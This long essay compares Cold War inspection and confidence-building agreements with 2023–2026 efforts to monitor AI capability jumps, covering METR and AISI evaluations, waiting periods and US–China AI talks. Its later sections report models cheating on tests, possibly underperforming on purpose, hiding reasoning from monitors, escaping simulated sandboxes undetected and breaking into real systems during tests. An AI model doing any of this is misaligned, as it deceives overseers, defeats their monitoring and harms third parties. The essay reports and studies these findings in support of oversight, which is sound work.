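Moscow did accept a direct line between the two capitals, which was easy to accept partly because it revealed nothing about either side's forces. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters to President Kennedy had taken about twelve hours to arrive and be translated. The two governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, and teleprinters were working by the end of August. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling had written that words might be enough after, say, an accidental nuclear explosion on a country's own base. In most emergencies, he thought, a government would also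 have to prove where its forces were, and it could not do that by teleprinter.

By 1969 the Western position had reversed. NATO's committee thought that reconnaissance had removed much of the posts' military value, and that negotiators would have a better chance if they tied posts to agreed reductions in forces, which Foster's instructions had forbidden him to do. The committee thought advance notice did not need agreed verification, because the allies could check it with their own means. By then Britain and the United States had also carried out First Look, a joint field trial of inspection of the kind Kistiakowsky had asked Eisenhower for a decade earlier.

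One obstacle was political rather than technical. NATO governments did not recognise East Germany, and even exchanging observers at military exercises worried them because East German officers might take part.

### Helsinki, 1975

That obstacle disappeared in the early 1970s, when West Germany signed treaties with Moscow, Warsaw and East Berlin, the four occupying powers reached an agreement on Berlin, and both German states joined the United Nations. The Soviet Union had wanted a European security conference since 1954, chiefly to confirm the existing order. NATO's conditions for attending included a settlement over Berlin, talks on reducing forces in central Europe and a place for human rights on the agenda, according to the short history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

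Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. Its *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament* popularised the term "confidence-building measures", which proposals about AI now borrow. The signatories undertook to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead. In the Soviet Union this applied only within 250 kilometres of the European frontier. Inviting observers was voluntary, no state could demand an inspection, and the undertaking was political, not legally binding.

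*The Stockholm Talks* (1983), an American policy paper hostile to Moscow, describes how observation worked in practice. Soviet officers kept Western observers in prepared stands, showed them set-piece manoeuvres and lent them defective binoculars. During the Polish crisis of 1980–81, when the Solidarity trade union was challenging the Communist government, the Soviet Union held some large exercises without proper notice. By Killian's reasoning, a missing notice was informative because notices had usually arrived in earlier years. In this case it was a sign of pressure on Poland, but no Soviet invasion followed.

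### Stockholm, 1986

A follow-up conference opened in Stockholm on 17 January 1984 and reached agreement on 22 September 1986. Its official end date was 19 September because the delegates had stopped the clock to meet their deadline. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the result the first arms control agreement since the SALT II treaty of 1979.

Governments now had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise or concentration of land forces with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if organised as a division or as two or more brigades or regiments. At 17,000 troops they had to invite observers from every other signatory. They could not hold an activity with more than 40,000 troops unless they had announced it a year ahead, or one with more than 75,000 unless they had forecast it two years ahead. That last rule came close to the limits on readiness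 that the Joint Chiefs had kept out of the 1958 talks, because it made a sudden large concentration a breach in itself.

Any signatory that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection from the ground, the air or both, and the other state had no right to refuse. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. Up to four inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request and stay for 48 hours.

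| | Soviet plan, November 1958 | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Soviet territory covered | A few border areas | 250 km from the frontier | All of it, to the Urals |
| What foreigners could watch | Railways, ports and main roads, with photographs from the air | Large exercises, if invited | Large exercises and troop concentrations |
| Notice | None | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
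| Inspection on demand | No | No | Yes, up to three a year per country |
| Conditions attached | Troop cuts and no nuclear weapons in Germany | None | None |

The zone had the same eastern limit as the one in the Western package of August 1957, and it included no American territory. Moscow had therefore given up the principle of equal areas that it had insisted on in the 1950s. In August 1987 American officers carried out the first inspection, of a Soviet exercise near Minsk, about 300 kilometres beyond the edge of the 1958 zone.

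The Stockholm agreement was much more modest than the 1958 plans in some ways. Three 48-hour inspections add up to six days a year, whereas officers at the 28 posts in the Warsaw Pact countries would have watched the railways all year. The agreement covered troops, included air forces only when they supported a large ground exercise, and left out missiles. The *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), now kept by the OSCE, also did not require hosts to show observers any restricted site, so the Soviet Union could still protect the secrets its experts had guarded in Geneva.

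### Narrower aims or a different Moscow?

The Soviet position changed during the Stockholm talks, while Western aims barely changed between January 1984 and September 1986. According to the U.S. Department of State, NATO submitted its package a week after the opening. The package included 45 days' notice, annual forecasts, observers and on-site inspection, which is very nearly what the final document contains. For eighteen months the Soviet side preferred general declarations, such as promises not to use force. The narrowness of the Western proposals cannot explain why it eventually agreed, since Moscow had rejected equally narrow proposals in 1962 and 1964.

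Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader in March 1985 and wanted better relations with the West, partly to relieve an economy burdened by military spending. His summit with President Reagan that November helped the talks progress, and in late August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to Stockholm to accept inspection. As recently as June 1983, according to *The Stockholm Talks*, the Soviet Union had maintained in the separate talks on troop reductions that a government could reject any particular inspection.

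The next treaty strengthens the case for a political explanation. In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan agreed in the INF Treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors visited Soviet missile bases and lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, although missiles had been the one subject Soviet experts would not discuss in 1958. The treaty did join inspection to disarmament, as Moscow had always demanded, but Moscow had already accepted inspection without any disarmament at Stockholm.

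Gorbachev is only part of the explanation, because the Soviet government had already agreed to the Helsinki notices under Leonid Brezhnev and, in 1983 under Yuri Andropov, to extend the zone to the Urals. Narrow aims did help in those cases, since Moscow could get a conference it wanted in exchange for a little openness. The settlement in Germany had also removed the quarrel that dominated the winter of 1958–59. Satellites further reduced what Moscow gave up by agreeing, because the West could already photograph most of what an inspector might see, though they had been in orbit for 26 years before Moscow accepted inspection on demand. Modest aims were enough to secure notices, but inspection that nobody could refuse required a Soviet government that wanted it.

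### Open Skies and the other agreements in 2026

In May 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's 1955 plan, and on 24 March 1992 members of NATO and of the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies. It came into force in 2002. Each party had to accept a yearly quota of unarmed flights over any part of its territory at 72 hours' notice, and every party could buy copies of the photographs. The cameras could show details down to 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The United States and Russia had satellites that showed more detail. The flights were most useful to countries without satellites, and they produced pictures that governments could share openly.

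The treaty has since lost both of the countries for which Eisenhower designed the idea, and most of the agreements that grew up around it have fared no better:

| Agreement | What it opened to inspection | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missile bases and factories | Ended in August 2019 |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | Tanks, artillery and aircraft, under agreed caps | Russia left in November 2023, and NATO's members suspended their part |
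| Open Skies, 1992 | All territory, from the air | Continues without the United States, which left in November 2020, and Russia, which left in December 2021 |
| New START, 2010 | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections stopped in March 2020, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 |
| Vienna Document, 2011 | Troops and exercises, as successor to Stockholm | Formally still in effect, but Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023 |

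Politics had produced these agreements, and it also undid them. The United States accused Russia of building a banned missile and of restricting Open Skies flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Russia cited Western support for Ukraine when it suspended New START in February 2023.

The rules that developed from the Stockholm agreement also had a gap that Russia learned to use. If the troops themselves had no warning of an exercise, their government did not have to give 42 days' notice and only had to report the exercise when it began. In February 2014, as Russian forces were taking Crimea, President Vladimir Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops, many of them near Ukraine.

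In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering on Ukraine's border. Russia did not answer, and stayed away from the meeting that Ukraine then called. Newspapers had been publishing commercial satellite photographs of the Russian camps for months. The American and British governments concluded that Russia would invade, but French and German officials doubted it until almost the last day, although they could see the same troops.

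## 2023 to 2026: whether monitoring can give early warning of a jump in AI capability

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) have a problem like the one that divided governments over the Russian troops in 2022. They can see companies buying chips and building data centres for stronger models, but they learn what a model can do only after it exists, and sometimes long after. Since 2023, two organisations in particular have tried to find out sooner. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced models and reviews companies' own risk assessments. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release.

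A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is larger or faster than outside observers expected, so nobody can identify one without a forecast. METR's best-known forecast uses the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes about half the time. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or doubled every three and a half months. If a new model multiplied the horizon by ten in that time, it would be a jump, because the trend predicts only a doubling. METR also warned that readers overstate the precision of these measurements, so a small jump could easily be a measurement error.

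The comparison with the surprise attack conference appears to be new. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, chose bank supervision as his precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Killian's distinction between readiness and intent is still useful for AI, but observers now have to guess at capability instead of intent. In 1958 they knew what a bomber could do but not whether a government meant to use it. AI companies announce that they mean to build more capable models, but observers don't know how capable the next one will be.

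### What outsiders can watch

Chip purchases and data centres give the longest notice. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, satellites can photograph it, and chip makers publish their sales every quarter. A one-gigawatt site can run about half a million advanced chips, at roughly two kilowatts each with cooling and networking, which limits what a company can train there. But the building looks the same from above whether it is training a new model, answering customers' questions or running AI agents that do research. Counting chips also misses better methods. If researchers learn to reach the same ability with a third of the computation, their company gains as much as if it had tripled its chips.

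A large training run is a more specific sign, and it begins months before the finished model exists. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes, or is certain to pass, a set amount of computation, but the public usually hears nothing. On 30 November 2026 Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If outsiders learned of the delay only from Amodei's essay, they would probably also miss a run that started six weeks early.

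Tests measure ability directly, but only after a model has been trained, and they may not include tasks hard enough to find its limits. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on its abilities. Relying partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, METR judged the model to be roughly on trend and probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

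Scores can be too high as well. About 34 per cent of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons have public solutions, which models may have seen in training, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, so a model that seems to have solved a hard task may only have exploited a flaw in the test. A model that recognises a test may also do worse on purpose, which would make its score too low.

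The strongest models may be ones that no customer has used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and current to 15 July, covered an internal system, called only "Model 2", that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anyone who followed only public releases would have missed it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they used internally. METR published the results nine weeks after the assessment period ended. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) argued that repeated checks of a whole company were much more promising for this kind of risk than checks of a single model at its public release.

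The share of AI research done by AI is the signal most closely connected with a jump, because faster research could make all the other advances come sooner. Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a critic, Nathan Calvin, included the figure in a list of complaints about Anthropic's conduct, and that Amodei replied that it was ordinary business.

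Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would be a poor guide to how fast research is going. If AI does some fraction of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research runs at 1 ÷ (1 − fraction) times its old speed.

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Automating half of the research work doubles its speed, and so does raising the automated share from 90 to 95 per cent. If the share rose by five points a month, an observer would see modest gains for more than a year, and then very large ones within a few months. Real research also has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, which would reduce these gains, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

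Companies have sometimes measured this signal badly. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It asked Anthropic for indicators that would give earlier warning.

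### The 3-SAT algorithm

On 16 October 2026 an internal Anthropic model made a discovery that none of these signals would have revealed. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, with three variables in each condition. Solving it means finding out whether any combination of values satisfies every condition, and *n* variables have 2ⁿ combinations. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*, whatever the method. Researchers later proved hundreds of results by assuming that the hypothesis was true.

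*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. The algorithm also counts how many combinations work, which is a harder problem, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean 4 confirms the result. OpenAI announced its own refutation the same day, 26 October. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck called the result the biggest surprise in 20 years, according to the Chinese news report *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (新智元, 2026).

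An outsider counting chips on 15 October would have learned nothing about the discovery, because the model already existed and there was no new training run to notice. A test of questions with known answers could not have included this problem, and a test of unsolved problems would have shown a score of zero until the model solved one. Most specialists believed the hypothesis, so few people would have thought to watch for its refutation.

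The case is weaker evidence that jumps in general ability are invisible. Two companies reached the same result at about the same time, which suggests that the best models at both had become good enough for this kind of work. Someone with access to those models might have predicted that a major result was likely that autumn, but not which one.

The surprise also did no practical harm. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reported that Anthropic's algorithm beats simple trial and error only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. But only Anthropic knew of the discovery between 16 and 26 October, and the same would have been true if the model had found a new way to break into common software.

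### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders could learn more by reading a company's internal evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. They published the review on 20 October and called it relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

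Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

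This conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it would not hold after a jump in capability. If the models are safe mostly because they are limited, losing those limits would remove the reason for confidence, and the same methods would have to detect the change. Anthropic lists among the weaknesses in its argument the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

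Anthropic expanded METR's access on 15 October, when it began giving six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same use of its internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report. Two more publications followed on 5 November. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public therefore learned in November that a warning might have been due by the middle of July.

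Part of the disagreement was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company had told the public in August that AI was doing so "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private report gave a central estimate just under two, with the caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Such estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, even though only 1.97 falls below a threshold of two.

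Readers could not check most of this themselves. The second publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Kistiakowsky had come home from Geneva with a similar worry, that inspectors would report exactly what a rival most wanted to know. Both concerns are reasonable, but the redactions leave the public to trust the few people who have seen the evidence. Even they were unsure, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

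### AISI's findings on monitoring

AISI studies a different kind of monitoring, in which a company watches its own AI agents while they work. Usually a second AI model reads the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down on the way to an answer. This reasoning also helps evaluators judge what a model can do, so it could help them notice a jump in capability. In a May 2026 report, AISI found that current methods largely worked but listed more than twenty ways in which they could deteriorate. Several of these had begun to happen by 2 December, when AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than AISI's researchers had expected.

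The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a test in which researchers had models solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning can therefore miss much more thinking than before.

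The researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following an instruction, the experiment measures their ability to hide reasoning, not how often they do so in ordinary use. Killian's problem of distinguishing a government's readiness from its intent therefore applies to models too.

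In the third experiment, the researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, which are not counted as attempts, so about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The researchers used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

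This evidence shows that a monitor's past record is a poor guide to how well it will work on the next model, because an improvement in the model can also weaken the monitor. Observers of bombers in 1958 did not have this problem, because a faster bomber was no harder to see on the runway. The evidence does not show that released models are escaping.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and he called on companies to slow down. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed barring a company that develops a significantly more capable model from using it to improve the abilities of future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the period. Amodei rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic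 itself would try a 14-day wait.

Critics thought the proposed waits were too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the idea but estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days, if required from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's 14-day waits would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept to them throughout, and that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone it by two or three days. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Häggström (2026), who wants the companies to stop, supposed in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control, so 14-day waits would gain 84 days in total.

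The wait could be more useful as time for evaluators to work. In 1958 no inspector could extend the warning of a missile attack beyond the missile's flight, but a waiting period lengthens the warning by rule. Recent experience gives some idea of how long evaluators and companies need:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside company's system during a test | January | 9 September | More than 7 months |
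| Anthropic's models may have crossed its early-warning threshold | By 15 July | 5 November | At least 16 weeks |
| Four companies' internal use of AI agents | 16 February to 16 March | 19 May | 9 weeks from the end |
| A Claude model found the 3-SAT algorithm | 16 October | 26 October | 10 days |

A 90-day wait starting on 15 July would have ended on 13 October, more than three weeks before METR published its doubts about the threshold. Evaluators already working inside the company could raise an alarm faster than they could publish a report, but 14 days would leave them very little time.

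Such a limit would also make observation more informative, by Killian's reasoning. Anthropic researchers now normally use the newest model. Under Amodei's rule, seeing one do so would be a sign that the company was breaking its word to get ahead, though it would not show that a jump had taken place.

People outside the company would almost certainly not see the breach, because the chips and electricity use would look the same whether the new model was designing its successor or taking safety tests. Inside the company, computer logs could show which staff used which model, and Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic has shown that it can search records on a large scale. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after finding that its models had broken into real systems during tests, the company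 scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first pass. But an earlier search had missed a whole set of transcripts, including the one with the January incident.

The wording of the rule would cause more trouble than the volume of records. Someone has to decide when training ends, which models are "significantly" more capable, and whether a tool for filtering data counts as research on future models. Suppose 2,000 researchers each send the new model 100 permitted requests a day, or 2.8 million over 14 days. If one in 100,000 is open to dispute, the evaluators will have 28 possible breaches to argue about, and a deliberate violation would be easy to miss among them. A simpler rule barring the research department from the new model would produce fewer innocent breaches, but safety researchers would also lose access unless they worked in a separate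 group.

Evaluators also need the freedom to report what they find. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close socially to Anthropic's staff and too dependent on the company's permission to act as a real check. METR acknowledges the social ties. Its November reviews are some evidence against this view, since it published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. But it had no power to make the company act, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. The law Amodei proposes would address the last weakness by requiring companies to admit evaluators.

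### Where the comparison fails

When a government plans a surprise attack, somebody on its side knows the plan, so a spy or an intercepted message could in principle reveal it. A jump in AI capability is partly a discovery, and it may surprise the developer as much as everyone else. Anthropic learned in August what one of its own models had done in January. An inspector with complete access to a company's offices could learn everything its staff knew, but the staff might not know what their next model could do.

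A false alarm in 1958 could have sent bombers towards the Soviet Union, whereas a false alarm about an AI model might delay a product or a research project by a few weeks, which is expensive but reversible. Evaluators can therefore act on much weaker evidence than Eisenhower could. A late warning is also more useful to them. A missile would have done its damage within half an hour of launch, but a company can still restrict a model or switch it off days after discovering what it can do, provided that the model has not already escaped or helped to build a successor.

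Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that checking companies' claims is the most urgent task. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She also argues that nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce something far more powerful. She wants outside investigators to run their own experiments and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Kistiakowsky had asked Eisenhower for something similar when he proposed practical trials of inspection.

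## 2021 to 2026: confidence-building over AI and the choice of what to inspect

Rivals who want to reassure each other have to agree on what each will reveal, whereas a company can admit outside investigators whenever it likes. In *AI and International Stability* (January 2021), the American defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre drew ideas from Cold War agreements, mainly for military AI. One of their suggestions was rules for autonomous ships and aircraft, based on the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on encounters between warships at sea.

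By 2023 researchers were applying the same approach to general AI models. A workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed hotlines, shared reports of incidents and joint testing, and other researchers proposed measures aimed at training itself. Most of the ideas have a military precedent:

| Measure | Nearest precedent | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large training run | Notice of exercises, 1975 | Its size and date, but not what the model will be able to do |
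| Notice of a dangerous finding | American–Soviet agreement on reporting nuclear accidents, 1971 | That a certain ability is within reach |
| Incident hotline | Moscow–Washington line, 1963 | Whatever the sender chooses to reveal |
| Exchange of test methods | Test-detection conference, 1958 | How the other side looks for danger |
| Declared data centres | Eisenhower's "blueprint", 1955 | Where the chips are and how many there are |
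| Inspection of chips | Control posts, 1955 | What the chips have been computing, if they keep records |

### Notices, joint tests and chips

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, described how AI developers might respond to a dangerous finding. Whenever a model failed a set of safety tests, its developer would pause certain research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after studying the new ability and putting safeguards in place. The notice would give rivals a reason to stop, but also a reason to cheat, because they would learn from it that the ability was achievable.

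In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic took an easier step by testing each other's models for safety problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). They tested only models that were already public, so neither company had to show the other what it was about to release.

Yonadav Shavit made the most detailed proposal for inspecting chips in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It would work roughly like this:

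1. Governments keep a register of advanced chips and their owners.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
3. The company keeps a record of how it trained the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and check that the company's record would have produced them.

Random checks suit this task better than they suited the search for a few missile sites, because a large training run needs many chips. If a secret run uses 1 per cent of the registered chips, inspectors who check 300 chips picked at random from the register have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run, but they can't check chips that aren't registered.

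Governments and chip makers took up the simpler idea of checking where a chip is. A trusted computer sends the chip a request that only that chip can process correctly, and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. In May 2025, American senators proposed requiring location checks on exported chips, and by the end of that year Nvidia had built software for such checks that customers could choose to install.

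The senators wanted to stop chips from being smuggled to China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips it sold there contained tracking devices or "back doors". The method might have served both sides, but Beijing first encountered it as a tool for enforcing American export controls, which will make it harder to propose as a mutual measure.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

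American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the talks did not continue after the change of president in Washington, mainly because of how the American side had staffed them. In 1959 Killian had made a similar complaint about temporary groups.

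The two sides had also understood the talks differently. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese government treated them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. The Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the aim as keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) called the agreement significant and underrated. Other Americans thought talks could backfire, and Semafor found that opinion did not divide neatly by party.

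The leaders went further in Washington in September, when they established a dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the two official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses AI. The texts otherwise match closely, so this difference matters much less than the 1958 argument over "preventing" and "reducing" surprise attack.

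Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained what would be serious enough to report or how much each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

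A channel could still do some good. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might take the intrusion for an attack by the American government. A prompt message admitting the accident would help, and it would be more convincing if it explained how to shut the agent out. But the American government can report only what it knows, so the channel depends on companies finding incidents promptly and reporting them to the government.

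Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two capitals need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who have never spoken to each other might reasonably suspect that a first message was a trick. Soviet officials said in 1962 that notices of military movements could be tricks too.

### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also presented the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should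 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Trump and Xi's agreement goes well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. They accepted a limit with no inspection to verify it, whereas the Western experts of 1958 had offered inspection without arms limits. An outsider can't tell from a missile's flight whether an officer considered the decision for ten minutes or approved a computer's advice in two seconds.

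The Chinese account was more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The report did not mention the military pledge, the incident channel or a session of the new dialogue, although an earlier Chinese statement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), had promised a November session. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

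### The laboratories' letter and the governments' positions

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and their number later rose to 1,224. They wrote, as Fortune (2026) reported, that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking for preparations to slow down, not for a slowdown now.

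The signatories had a reason to go to a government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing belief among AI developers that progress might soon have to slow, though any laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind. A company that paused for three months would lose customers and staff to the others, and the world would gain little. If all of them paused together, each would keep its place, but each would need to be able to see that the others had stopped.

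American officials have applied the same reasoning to countries and drawn the opposite conclusion. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying in September that "we can't pause" because China would not, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead. President Trump called warnings about human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Even after agreeing to the incident channel, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

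The Chinese government at first dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as fearmongering meant to help the United States. Each government thus suspected that a pause would favour the other. Chinese leaders have since spoken more warmly of cooperation and human control, but the September agreement does not limit how fast either country may develop AI.

European Union law already provides for notice and inspection. Developers must report very large training runs, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI because their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the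 law exempts such testing as research.

The European system combines inspection with rules, as Kistiakowsky wanted, and companies that refuse it risk losing a large market. But it doesn't show Washington or Beijing what the other is doing, and a developer that never sells its strongest model in Europe has less to fear from it.

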